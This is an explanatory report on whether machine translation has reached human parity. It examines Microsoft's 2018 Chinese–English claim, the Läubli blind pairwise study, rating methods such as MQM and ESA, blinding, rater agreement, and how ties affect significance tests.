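# Has machine translation reached human parity? How studies ranking human against machine translation are designed, and what they can establish

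## What a claim of human parity says

Human parity is the claim that machine translations are as good as human ones, on a stated set of texts, by a stated test. People have graded machine translations since at least the 1960s, and for most of that time human translators were so clearly better that nobody needed a careful study to show it. In March 2018, a team at Microsoft announced that its system had reached "human parity" on Chinese news stories. A year later, the organisers of the field's main annual competition credited a Facebook system with "super-human" translation from English to German, as quoted in Poibeau (2022), *On "Human Parity" and "Super Human Performance" in Machine Translation Evaluation*. Much of the dispute since 2018 has been about which texts and tests were used.

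### How people judge translations

Testing whether a machine translates as well as people requires a human evaluation, a study in which people read translations and judge how good they are. Software can score translations more cheaply, usually by measuring how closely they match a human reference, a translation that a person has already made of the same text. But most sentences have many correct translations, so a score can depend heavily on which reference is used. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018), which reported the Microsoft result, gives an extreme case. One of its references came from translators who had corrected the output of Google Translate. Against that reference, Google's system scored 47.0 on BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap, and Microsoft's best system scored 29.9. Against a reference that translators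 had written from scratch, Google scored 17.7 and Microsoft 20.7. Human raters put Google last of nine candidates.

Raters usually judge two qualities. Adequacy is how fully and correctly a translation conveys the meaning of the source. Fluency is how well it reads in the target language, and raters usually judge it without seeing the source. A translation can have one without the other. For example, "Take two tablets a day" is fluent English, but it is an inadequate translation if the dose in the source is three tablets.

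The simplest way to collect a judgment is direct assessment, in which a rater sees one translation at a time and scores it from 0 to 100. Some raters are stricter than others, so analysts usually convert each rater's scores into z-scores, which show how many standard deviations a score lies above or below that rater's average. In pairwise ranking, a rater sees two translations of the same text side by side and picks the better one or declares a tie. According to *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), raters agree with each other more when they rank than when they pick a point on a rating scale, but a ranking doesn't show how much better the winner was.

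Neither method records what was wrong with the worse translation. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) does, because raters mark every error and label its type and severity, and the score is calculated from those errors. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) proposed a version in which most minor errors add 1 point and most major errors add 5, so a lower score is better. At these weights, a segment (the unit that raters judge, usually a sentence or a paragraph) with one major and two minor errors scores 7. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart.

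MQM needs trained experts and a lot of their time. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it costs up to about ten times as much per segment as direct assessment. The paper proposes a cheaper method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which raters mark each faulty stretch of text as a minor or major error, without naming the type, and then give an overall score from 0 to 100 with the marks still in view. In an English-to-German trial, ESA put 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as an earlier set of expert MQM ratings, and a new round of MQM reached the same level of agreement. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a variant that shows raters several translations at once, partly because a mistake in one makes mistakes in the others easier to find.

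These methods owe their standing mostly to WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which began as a workshop in 2006. Each year its organisers collect texts, invite research groups and companies to translate them by machine, and have people evaluate many systems on the same test set. WMT started with adequacy and fluency scores, then moved to ranking in 2008 and to direct assessment in 2017. In 2025, raters used ESA for most language pairs and MQM for two, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). WMT planned to switch to contrastive evaluation in 2026 (WMT, 2026).

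A WMT results table sorts the candidates into ranking clusters. A ranking cluster is a group of systems that the significance test did not separate, meaning that chance could plausibly have produced the differences between them. The organisers often enter a human reference as another candidate, so the table can also serve as a test of parity, even if nobody intended it as one.

### The Microsoft study of 2018

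Hassan and colleagues begin with an intuitive definition. If a bilingual person judges a human's translation and a machine's translation to be equivalent in quality, the machine has achieved human parity. They then swap it for a statistical definition, which they use for the rest of the paper: the machine has achieved parity if there is no statistically significant difference between the scores that raters give to its translations of a test set and the scores they give to the human ones. (Failing to find a difference is weaker than showing that there is none.)

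The test set came from WMT 2017 and held about 2,000 sentences from online newspapers, though half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English. The raters were bilingual crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online and need not be translators. Each saw one Chinese sentence and one English candidate, without the rest of the article, and moved a slider to show how accurately the candidate managed to "convey the semantics of the source text". This method is called source-based direct assessment, because raters judge the translation against the original rather than a reference translation. Fifteen workers took part in each round, and three scored each item. The researchers included deliberately damaged translations to detect workers who scored at random.

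Three of the nine candidates were versions of Microsoft's research system, each of which combined the output of several models. Three were human translations, one of them made by correcting Google's output. The other three were the public systems of Microsoft and Google and the Sogou system that had done best at WMT 2017.

| Candidate | Mean score (0–100) | Mean z-score | Ranking cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
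| Microsoft research system, Combo-6 | 69.0 | 0.237 | 1 |
| Human translation from scratch | 68.5 | 0.220 | 1 |
| Microsoft research system, Combo-5 | 68.9 | 0.216 | 1 |
| Microsoft research system, Combo-4 | 68.6 | 0.211 | 1 |
| Google output corrected by humans | 67.3 | 0.141 | 2 |
| Sogou | 62.3 | −0.094 | 3 |
| WMT's original human reference | 62.1 | −0.115 | 3 |
| Microsoft's public system | 56.0 | −0.398 | 4 |
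| Google's public system | 54.1 | −0.468 | 4 |

The scores pool three rounds on one sample of sentences, so each candidate has at least 1,827 scores, but on far fewer distinct texts. The parity claim is only that the best machine, Combo-6, shares a cluster with the from-scratch human translation. Combo-6's half-point lead means little. In three further rounds on other samples, the human translation scored higher than the best machine each time, by 0.4 to 2.1 points, and the test again found no significant difference between the two.

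Under the team's definition, a machine can reach parity without outperforming the human or producing error-free output. They counted errors in 500 sentences from Combo-6 and found wrong words in 7.6% of them, bad grammar in 6.3% and missing words in 5.5%. They did not run the same count on the human translation, so the machine's error rates can't be compared with the human's. They also wrote that parity holds with respect to one specific set of human translations and does not automatically extend to other kinds of text or other languages.

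Microsoft's press material kept some of this caution. The announcement refers to sentences from news articles, and in it Arul Menezes, who helped lead the project, calls Chinese and English a "best-case situation" for data. The company's product blog post, *Neural Machine Translation reaches historic milestone* (2018), was less careful. Its opening sentence credits the software with "the same accuracy as a human" when it translates Chinese into English, and the post doesn't mention news stories until the next paragraph. Poibeau complains of this pattern, in which researchers state the limits in the body of a paper but omit them from the title, and headlines follow the title.

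### Indistinguishable, equal on average, interchangeable

Even when a claim of parity states all its limits, "parity" can mean several things. It can mean that raters cannot tell which text is the machine's, that the two sets of translations are equal in average quality, or that for each text, either translation could replace the other without leaving the reader worse off. A few invented cases show that one of these can be true when another is false.

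Suppose a clinic has four leaflets to translate. Raters give each of a human translator's versions 80 out of 100. A machine's versions get 100 for three leaflets and 20 for the fourth, which omits the "not" from a warning about alcohol. Both average 80, so a study of average quality would find them equal, but the clinic still could not use the machine's fourth leaflet in place of the human's.

Läubli and colleagues showed professional translators isolated sentences and asked whether Microsoft's best translation or a human translation made from scratch was more adequate. Out of 208 judgments, 103 favoured the machine, 86 favoured the human and 19 were ties. Neither was significantly preferred, as one would expect if their average quality were equal. But in nine judgments out of ten, the rater thought one translation was better. Some of those choices are surely noise, since people who look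 for a difference tend to find one, and a preference can be slight. Still, it is hard to read these numbers as evidence that the two translations of a given sentence were interchangeable.

Two translations can be equal in quality and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose a museum needs object labels, and the machine writes every date as "14 March" while the human writes "March 14". A rater who has noticed this can pick out the machine's label every time, but she still scores both versions 90, since any visitor could use either.

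A machine's translations can also be indistinguishable from a human's and still be worse. For example, a law firm might have the same ten contracts translated by a person and by a machine. All twenty translations read like competent human work, but in four of the machine's, a deadline of 30 days has become 13. Raters asked to guess which translations are the machine's do no better than chance, because a tired person could make the same mistake. Raters who check the translations against the source rightly prefer the human's version in those four cases. Whether raters can identify the machine's work also depends on what they know. If they are told that this machine garbles numbers, they will start to catch it.

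The one dependable link among the three is that interchangeability implies equal averages. If the two translations of every text are within some small distance of each other in quality, the averages must be within that distance too. The clinic's leaflets show that the reverse does not hold.

Hassan and colleagues tested average quality. Their intuitive definition, in which a person compares one translation with another, is close to interchangeability, but they shift to average quality when they generalise from a single sentence to the scores of a whole test set. Raters were not asked to spot the machine, though a casual reader could easily think they tried and failed, because the paper describes the machine's quality as statistically "indistinguishable" from the human's. An average also cannot guarantee the quality of a particular document, but somebody with one document to translate will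 probably read "the same accuracy as a human" as a promise about that document.

Poibeau's deeper objection is to the word "parity", which suggests that machines can replace people. Some of the technical reasons for that objection are now out of date. In 2022 most systems translated sentence by sentence and so made mistakes with pronouns, but WMT now gives them whole documents. The point about replacement holds up better, because replacing a translator requires interchangeability, which the headline studies did not measure.

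### The blanks in the claim

The 2018 result was roughly that bilingual crowd workers, judging translations of single sentences from Chinese news only on meaning, gave Microsoft's best system an average score that did not differ significantly from the average for one vendor's from-scratch translation. Changing nearly any of these details could have changed the conclusion.

Whether a system reaches human parity depends on which human translation it is compared with. Microsoft's system tied with one human translation and beat two others in the same table. Had the team used only WMT's original reference, which was known to contain errors, it could have reported that its system beat human translators by seven points. Läubli and colleagues ordered a second professional translation of the same news and had professional translators compare it with Microsoft's human translation. On single sentences,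 the raters found Microsoft's human translation more adequate in 56.7% of judgments and the new one in 32.7%. The difference was significant, so these two human translations are not at parity by the statistical definition.

The problem persisted in WMT's 2026 test, which had some human entries written from scratch and others made by correcting machine output. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), the corrected entries have an average rank of 1.3 and the from-scratch entries 13.3. Those ranks come from an automatic metric, not human judges, so they are weak evidence of which kind is better. Still, anyone claiming that a system is "as good as a human" needs to specify which kind of human translation they mean. For ten of that year's language pairs, no human translation of any kind was available at first, so Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the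 Blind*, had to build substitute references by machine.

Texts and language pairs also matter, and their effects are hard to separate from the choice of translator. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports where the human reference ranked in WMT's MQM campaigns. In 2023 it ranked first of 13 for both English to German and Hebrew to English, but twelfth of 16 for Chinese to English. Raters marked at least one error in 87% of the Chinese-to-English reference's segments, so a weak human translation could explain much of its low rank, though machines may also have been stronger at Chinese.

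The result also depends on who the judges are and what they are asked. Freitag and colleagues gave crowd workers and professional translators the same 0-to-6 scale and the same ten Chinese-to-English candidates. The crowd workers ranked one of the human translations seventh, while the professionals ranked it second, behind only the other human translation. The question can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), the leading machine systems scored higher than the human reference on accuracy but lower on fluency, and a combined score put the human and the two best machines in a single cluster. Each of these results is a defensible answer to "which is better?", but Microsoft's raters in 2018 judged only meaning.

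Screen layout can change how a human translation ranks. Zouhar and colleagues had professional translators score ten English-to-Japanese translations, one of them human, under several layouts. The human translation had the fifth-highest average score when translations were shown one at a time, and the third-highest when they were shown three side by side. The gaps in the one-at-a-time layout were only about a point, so the exact ranks shouldn't be given much weight. But if a study reports that a machine beat the human by a gap that small, the result partly reflects the study's interface.

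The 2018 study did not state how far apart the machine and human scores could be and still count as equal. Half a point on a 100-point scale seems small, but in the same table a difference of 1.2 points was enough to put the corrected Google output in a lower cluster than the from-scratch translation, and it is unclear whether a reader would notice 1.2 points. For comparison, Zouhar and colleagues let their raters score only in steps of five, and their guidelines describe everything from 65 to 80 as good text that needs light proofreading. A significance test cannot determine which differences matter to the people who will use the translations, so someone has to decide that, preferably before seeing the scores.

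## How a blind pairwise study is run

In a blind pairwise study, raters rank a human translation against a machine one without knowing which is which. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, ran such a study on the translations behind Microsoft's claim of parity. They reused the output of Combo-6 and the human translation that Hassan and colleagues had found to be at parity with it, but changed how raters judged them. The study was small, and its appendix lists every rater's totals, so readers can follow it from the choice of texts to the final counts.

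### Texts, raters and questions

Microsoft had asked crowd workers to score single sentences. Läubli and colleagues expected that professional translators who compared whole documents would prefer the human version. Such a comparison changes the raters, the task and the amount of text all at once, so a different result wouldn't have shown which change was responsible. They therefore had the same professionals judge both isolated sentences and whole documents. Some judged adequacy with the Chinese source in view, and others judged fluency from the English alone. Two amounts of text and two questions give four conditions, a 2×2 design.

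The texts came from the WMT 2017 test set, but only from its 123 articles that were originally in Chinese, which averaged about eight sentences each. From these the researchers drew 55 documents and two sets of 120 sentences at random. (In their longer account of 2020, Läubli and colleagues describe two sets of documents as well, with two raters working on each set.)

The raters came from ProZ, an online marketplace for freelance translators. Each needed at least three years of professional experience and good reviews from clients. Two of the four adequacy raters were native speakers of Chinese, one of English and one of both. The four fluency raters were native speakers of English. Raters were paid an average of $188.75 for 55 documents and 120 sentences, so the whole panel, including one replacement, cost about $1,700.

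Adequacy raters answered the question "Which translation expresses the meaning of the source text more adequately?", and fluency raters answered "Which text is better English?" Both groups could declare a tie, and nobody told them how to weigh one kind of error against another.

### Shuffling and traps

Each rater saw the items in random order, with the human translation randomly placed on the left or right. If it had always been on the left, a rater could have noticed after a few screens which side tended to be better and stopped reading so closely.

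Läubli and colleagues also planned that no rater would see the same text both as a single sentence and as part of a document, because someone who has read the document knows context that the sentence doesn't contain. But four raters, two on each question, judged some sentences from documents they had also read. The researchers discarded all the sentence judgments from those four, which made up half of the sentence data.

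Each rater's batch also contained traps, which the paper calls spam items. In 5 of the 55 documents and 16 of the 120 sentences, the researchers shuffled the words of one translation into nonsense, leaving only a little at the beginning and end intact. Anyone who rates the nonsense as better than the real translation, or as equally good, probably hasn't read both. One fluency rater did badly on the document traps, so the researchers discarded that person's document judgments and hired another translator to redo them. Leaving that person's documents aside, raters missed 1 of 40 document traps and 5 of 128 sentence traps, each time by calling a tie. (The sentence figure includes the four raters whose sentence judgments the researchers threw out.)

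Careless raters are a bigger problem here than in most experiments because random answers push the counts towards an even split, which is a success under Microsoft's definition of parity. Traps of this kind only catch raters who don't read. A rater could pass every one and still overlook a wrong date or a mistranslated verb, so a study would have to plant some realistic errors to detect this.

Ready-made software now handles much of this work. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes the tool that WMT is using for its 2026 evaluation. The tool has built-in tutorials and attention checks, and it shows results only when the organisers ask for them, to discourage mid-study decisions based on the scores so far.

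### The counts

| Question and unit | Human better | Machine better | Tie | Total | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, sentences | 86 | 103 | 19 | 208 | p = 0.244 |
| Adequacy, documents | 104 | 74 | 22 | 200 | p < 0.05 |
| Fluency, sentences | 106 | 66 | 36 | 208 | p < 0.01 |
| Fluency, documents | 99 | 44 | 57 | 200 | p < 0.001 |

For each condition, the main text of the paper gives x, the number of times raters chose the human translation, and n, the number of choices excluding ties. For sentence fluency, x is 106 and n is 172, so raters chose the machine translation 66 times. The two raters who remained after the exclusions each judged 104 sentences, not counting the traps, so 36 of their 208 judgments must have been ties. For document fluency, x is 99 and n is 143, so raters chose the machine translation 44 times. Four raters judged 50 documents each, which leaves 57 ties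 out of 200 judgments.

The p-values come from a sign test, which excludes ties and calculates how often a split at least as uneven would occur if raters were equally likely to prefer either translation. Excluding ties can affect the result. On single sentences, adequacy raters had no significant preference, which agrees with Microsoft's result despite the different raters and task. On whole documents, they preferred the human translation, probably because some errors only show when sentences are read together.

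The human translation did better on fluency than on adequacy, which surprised the researchers because fluency was considered the main strength of neural systems. They were wary of concluding that adequacy was Combo-6's real strength, because it tended to translate more literally than the human did, and most of the adequacy raters were native Chinese speakers, who may have been more forgiving of English that followed Chinese phrasing.

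These totals depend heavily on individual raters. Of the two behind the adequacy result for sentences, one split evenly, 44 to 44, and the other chose the machine 59 times and the human 42 times, so the machine's entire lead of 17 comes from one person. The researchers discarded the sentence judgments of two other adequacy raters, who favored the human translation 98 to 76, although reading the documents may have helped them. The total of 103 to 86 is therefore not even weak evidence that the machine was ahead.

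The fluency result for sentences has a similar weakness. One of its two raters was the one who had failed the document traps. Keeping this rater's sentence judgments was defensible because the rater missed none of the sentence traps, but those judgments favoured the human translation by 64 to 36 and account for most of its lead. The other rater favoured it by 42 to 30, which would not have been significant alone.

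### What blinding prevents

People judge a translation differently when they believe a machine made it. Asscher and Glikson, in *Human evaluations of machine translation in an ethically charged situation*, tested this online with 284 participants. The translation served an immigrant worker in an encounter with someone more powerful, and only its stated origin varied. Participants thought it less accurate and reliable, and less likely to help the worker, when it was presented as machine translation. Professional translators were as biased as the other participants.

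Experiments on other kinds of writing suggest how much labels can influence readers' choices. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), people chose between a human text and an AI's rephrasing of it. Without labels, the AI's version got 51.2% of the votes. When the experimenters falsely labelled it "Human Generated", it got 68.4%.

*The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports a smaller effect among people judging literary style. They picked the AI's version 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when the experimenters swapped them. The human label named a celebrated writer, Queneau, so some of the difference may be respect for him rather than for humans in general. The same pattern appeared in follow-up experiments with plainer labels, but all the judges in those were AI models.

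Beliefs about a translation's origin can also change how closely people read it, and not always to the machine's disadvantage. Li and Daems (2025), in *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student revision quality?*, describe an experiment that Daems and Macken published in 2020. Professional translators corrected existing translations, and the researchers misled some of them about the text's origin. The translators made the most changes, and improved the text most, when correcting machine output that they believed was a person's work.

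### What blinding cannot prevent

After the label is removed, the text still contains all its clues to whether a human or a machine translated it. Li and Daems gave 16 Chinese students of translation two four-sentence passages, one from a news text and one from a literary essay. Each student got one passage translated into English by a human and the other by DeepL, a public translation system. Before the experiment, Li and Daems had corrected an error in one of DeepL's translations so that the human and machine versions had errors equal in number and severity.

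The students still guessed the origin correctly in 25 of 32 cases, so matching the translations on errors hadn't made them indistinguishable. All eight who read the human's literary passage recognised it as human, and seven of the eight who read DeepL's news passage recognised it as a machine's. The human's news passage was the only one on which they did no better than chance, with four right and four wrong. The translations were very short and a single undergraduate had written the human ones, so the exact rates won't carry over to professional work or newer systems.

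The students' main clue was literalness, such as sentences that followed the Chinese word order too closely. Literalness is also a fault, so a rater may reject a stiff sentence because they dislike the stiffness or because they suspect a machine, and the recorded choice is the same either way. Editing out the stiffness would change what the study is supposed to measure.

Layout differences are easier to fix, though some can remain. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, compared published human translations of 15 recent novels with translations by a team of AI agents. They removed footnotes and gave both versions the same style of quotation marks. Readers who correctly identified the machine translation still mentioned formatting, such as scene dividers and paragraph breaks, more often than those who got it wrong. Formatting separated the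 two groups better than any other clue.

Raters may also recognise a system they know. Combo-6 was a research system, so a freelancer in 2018 was unlikely to know its style. Recent comparisons include public models such as Gemini and Claude, and a translator who corrects that kind of output every week may recognise it within a sentence or two. Someone rating from home could also paste the source into a chatbot and see which candidate matches the output. Raters could likewise recognise or look up a human translation that is already in print.

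### Asking raters to guess

Researchers can check whether the blinding worked by asking raters which translation they think is the machine's. Ferstler and colleagues did this with 15 keen readers, who read the human and machine translations of the openings of two novels, about 30 pages each. After reading a single version, they were right about its origin in 34 of 60 cases. After reading both, they picked out the machine's version in 17 of 30 cases. Neither result is significantly better than chance.

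That is fairly weak reassurance, because a study with 30 guesses would get a significant result only about one time in three even if readers could identify the machine 65% of the time.

The same readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, and in 28 of 30 they believed the version they preferred was the human one. All 11 readers who preferred the machine translation thought a person had written it. Readers may have preferred a version because it seemed human, or decided it was human because they preferred it, and the counts can't show which.

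This makes the accuracy of raters' guesses hard to interpret. Suppose the human translation is plainly better in 80% of pairs, and raters assume the better one is human. They will guess right 80% of the time by judging quality alone. A researcher who looked only at the accuracy might conclude that the blind had failed and distrust a sound result.

Asking raters to explain their guesses helps show whether they relied on a clue that has little to do with quality, such as scene dividers, or mostly repeated a preference, as when they mention clumsy sentences. Their reasons still need some scepticism. Some of the readers treated long dashes as a sign of AI, which misled at least one of them. Of the 20 guesses that readers called "very" or "extremely" confident after reading both versions, 8 were wrong.

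The timing of the question also matters. Ferstler and colleagues asked readers to guess after each single reading, before they chose between the two versions, so readers already knew when choosing that they were trying to spot a machine translation. Asking only at the end would avoid this, but the preference could then influence the guess. Läubli and colleagues report no guesses, so we can't tell how well the blinding worked in their study.

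An average near chance can also hide people who do notice a difference. Farrell (2026), in *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, gave 69 translators three Italian short stories, two by ChatGPT and one by a human author. None was a translation. The average ratings were inconclusive, but 16.2% of the translators told the AI's stories from the human's, a statistically significant share. Nearly as many got it backwards, often because they relied on impressions such as emotional tone. Some of them may have noticed a real difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In a preference study, both groups could have voted according to who they believed wrote each text, which is a reason to compare the preferences of people who guessed right with those of everyone else.

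### How much the raters agreed

If two raters judge the same pair of translations, they will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of cases in which two raters gave the same answer, and P(E) is the share in which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance.

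When Läubli and colleagues had raters compare the fluency of whole documents, the raters gave the same answer 55% of the time. They called a tie in 28.5% of all judgments. Two raters who answered at random, calling ties at that rate and dividing the rest evenly between the two translations, would both say "tie" in about 8% of cases and both pick the same translation in about 26%. The agreement expected by chance, P(E), is therefore about 34%. Kappa is then (0.55 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or 0.32, which matches the published figure.

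| Condition | Same answer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, sentences | 50% | 0.14 |
| Adequacy, documents | 49% | 0.13 |
| Fluency, sentences | 45% | 0.13 |
| Fluency, documents | 55% | 0.32 |

A kappa of 0.13 means that the raters' agreement was about an eighth of the way from chance to perfect. Knowing that one rater preferred the human translation of an article would barely help you predict another rater's choice. Kappas of around 0.3 are typical when people rank machine translations against each other, so agreement in three of the four conditions was low even for this kind of work.

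Läubli and colleagues attribute the disagreement between raters to the translations being close in quality and to the raters having no shared rule for what counts as worse. The first explanation fits Ferstler and colleagues' results with novels. After the full reading, their readers compared the two versions side by side in passages of about 300 words. Two readers of the same passage preferred the same version 63.7% of the time, and this rose to 79.5% for passages where both thought one version was much better. The lack of a shared rule shows in how often raters called ties. One adequacy rater never called a tie on a document, while another called 15 in 50.

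The totals can be informative even when agreement between raters is low. If each rater is only slightly more likely to choose the better translation, a few hundred judgments can reveal that preference. When Läubli and colleagues combined the raters' votes on each item, the preference became clearer in every condition except when raters judged the adequacy of individual sentences. But noisy judgments, like careless reading, make real differences harder to detect, so a finding of "no significant difference" becomes more likely.

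### One translation at a time, or several

Showing both translations to the same person removes one large source of noise, because that person's strictness affects both judgments. When translations are scored separately, a strict rater can end up with most of the human translations and a lenient one with most of the machine's, which gives the machine an advantage unrelated to quality. Converting scores to z-scores corrects part of this.

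In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), Song, Riley and colleagues had professional translators judge the same news translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time with MQM, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing between two translations without marking errors. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

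For English to German, agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.23 with ordinary MQM, which shows one translation at a time, 0.36 with side-by-side error marking, and 0.24 with a plain choice between translations. For Chinese to English, the figures were 0.22, 0.25 and 0.24. Raters making a plain choice therefore agreed only slightly more than raters using ordinary MQM, and most of the gain came from comparing translations and marking errors at the same time.

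The effect on consistency was much larger. Sometimes both translations contain the same mistake, which a rater should mark in both. For the Chinese-to-English pairs, raters marked such shared errors consistently about 27% of the time when they saw one translation at a time, and 67.5% when they saw the two together. This matters for parity because a rater who marks a mistake in the human translation but misses it in the machine translation will rate the two differently for an error they share.

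Song and colleagues report that simply choosing the better translation cost about a third less than MQM but captured subtle differences in quality less well. All three methods ranked the systems consistently. The amount of text probably affects a study's budget more than the method does. Collecting as many judgments on whole documents as on single sentences multiplies the reading by the number of sentences per document, which was about eight in the 2018 news articles.

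Contrastive ESA can put several translations on one screen and still collect the marked errors and scores of ordinary ESA. Zouhar and colleagues tried it with one to four translations at once:

| Translations per screen | Seconds per segment | Gap between two raters' scores (points) | Stability of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 0.813 |
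| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 0.797 |

Stability is how closely a ranking from part of the data matches the ranking from all of it, where 1 means an identical order. Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at once, which took 31% less time than showing one at a time and gave the smallest gap between raters. The time saving is the convincing reason, because the differences in stability are tiny and a 17-point gap between two raters on the same translation is still large. In a separate small trial with one translation per screen, clearer instructions and a simpler scale also reduced the gap between raters, from 15.9 points to 13.4.

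Showing translations together affects their scores. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one was on the same screen. Zouhar and colleagues consider this effect negligible, although it is about as large as Combo-6's entire lead in 2018. Assigning the groupings at random should spread it across the candidates.

The main advantage of Contrastive ESA over a plain choice is that it records the size of the difference. Suppose a person and a machine each translate 100 recipes. The machine's version reads slightly better in 60 of them but gives the wrong oven temperature in the other 40. Raters who only choose the better version will prefer the machine by 60 to 40, even though a cook would be right to prefer the human. A plain choice also doesn't show whether both translations were excellent or both unusable.

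A simple remedy is to let raters say how strongly they prefer one translation. Song and colleagues offered five answers, from "much better" on one side through "about the same" to "much better" on the other. In the passage-by-passage comparison of novels, Ferstler and colleagues recorded 522 preferences for the human translation, 205 of them strong, and 250 for the machine translation, 54 of them strong. The human translation led by about two to one among all preferences and by nearly four to one among the strong ones.

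## How ties are counted

Of the 200 judgments Läubli and colleagues collected on the fluency of whole documents, 57 were ties, which the sign test excluded. Excluding ties is standard practice and works well for testing whether raters prefer human or machine translation, but it can badly mislead readers about how strong that preference is.

### What a tie can mean

Raters may call a tie because the two translations are equally good, as when one translation of a recipe has "stir" and the other has "mix". They may also call a tie when one translation has a wrong date, the other has a garbled sentence, and the two faults seem about equally bad. Those translations may be equal in quality, but they aren't interchangeable. Sometimes one translation is better but the rater can't tell, perhaps because the source contains a legal term the rater doesn't know. Some raters also don't compare the translations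 carefully, which is probably why a few of the 2018 study's traps ended in ties.

A single "tie" button hides these differences. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) reports that BigCodeArena, a site where people compare programs written by AI models, has separate buttons for "Tie" and "Both Bad". A parity study could make the same distinction, since matching a bad human translation isn't much of an achievement.

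Ties are more common when quality is close. Lee examined votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two AI models' answers, for pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes. The median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% among pairs whose win rates were within 10 points of even. A high tie rate is therefore some evidence that two candidates are close in quality, though any particular tie could mean something else.

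Researchers can also create ties when they combine votes. In *Revisiting Context Choices for Context-aware Machine Translation* (2021), five evaluators compared two systems' translations of each sentence, and a sentence counted as a win or a loss only if their votes added up to a clear margin. Of the 400 sentences in each translation direction, 221 became ties in one and 232 in the other. These would include any sentence with two votes for each system and one for neither, although four of the five evaluators saw a difference. When Läubli and colleagues took majority votes on the adequacy of single sentences, the share of ties rose from 9% to 32%, presumably because raters who disagreed cancelled each other out.

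### How the question changes the tie rate

In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues told raters to rank two translations equally "if they are of the same quality". Song and colleagues gave raters "about the same" as the middle answer. A rater who sees a tiny difference should pick a winner under the first wording but could reasonably call a tie under the second, so tie rates from the two studies aren't comparable.

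The rating scale also affects the number of ties. In WMT's old ranking task, raters gave each of five translations a rank from 1 to 5 and could use a rank more than once. Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011) found in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* that 16.8% of the resulting pairwise comparisons were ties. Someone choosing ranks at random would have produced 20%, because two translations would get the same rank a fifth of the time.

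This problem has a longer history in food testing. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) describes it as well established that many people report a preference between two identical samples, even when they could answer "no preference". Raters would immediately notice that two texts were identical, so the closest equivalent in translation is a pair of human translations. When Läubli and colleagues had raters compare two professional translations of the same sentences in 2020, 10.6% of judgments were ties. The rate for human against machine translation was 9.1%. You'd expect a low tie rate between any two competent translators, so it isn't evidence of anything peculiar to machines.

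A study can also force a choice by removing the tie option. Compusense's *Historical Developments in the ASTM Guide for Sensory Claim Substantiation* describes how food researchers have moved away from this. The guide's 1998 edition had interviewers ask for a preference and accept "no preference" only from people who volunteered it, while the 2016 edition puts the option on the ballot. Forced answers are easy to analyse, but it's unclear what they mean when people have no preference. Such people add noise if they choose at random, and can also add bias if they share a habit, such as picking the shorter text.

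### Dropping ties or splitting them

Until 2011, WMT's organisers counted a tie as a success for both systems. Bojar and colleagues showed how much this mattered for two English-to-Czech systems in the 2010 results. The first two rows below are their figures, and the last two follow from them.

| How a tie counts | CU-Bojar | PC-Trans |
|---|---|---|
| As a win for both | 65.6% | 62.1% |
| As a win for neither | 45.0% | 49.4% |
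| Left out | 56.7% | 56.6% |
| As half a win for each | 55.3% | 55.8% |

CU-Bojar tied in about 21% of its comparisons and PC-Trans in about 13%. Bojar and colleagues suspect that PC-Trans, a commercial system tuned by hand for years, tied less often because its output was noticeably unlike its competitors'. CU-Bojar's resemblance to the other systems raised its score when ties counted as wins and lowered it when they counted as non-wins. Under either of the fairer rules, the two systems score almost the same.

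Bojar and colleagues recommended leaving ties out, and WMT did so in 2012 and 2013. The sign test follows the same rule. With H judgments for the human, M for the machine and T ties, it uses only the n = H + M decisive ones. If raters had no preference overall, the chance of exactly k votes for the human would be

P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × (1/2)ⁿ

The p-value is the sum of these chances over every split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) applies this test to the claims from WMT 2019, again excluding ties.

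Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014), in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, argue that if raters nearly always judge two systems equivalent, the final ranking should reflect that. This argument is even stronger in a parity study, because near-constant ties are the most direct support possible for a claim of parity.

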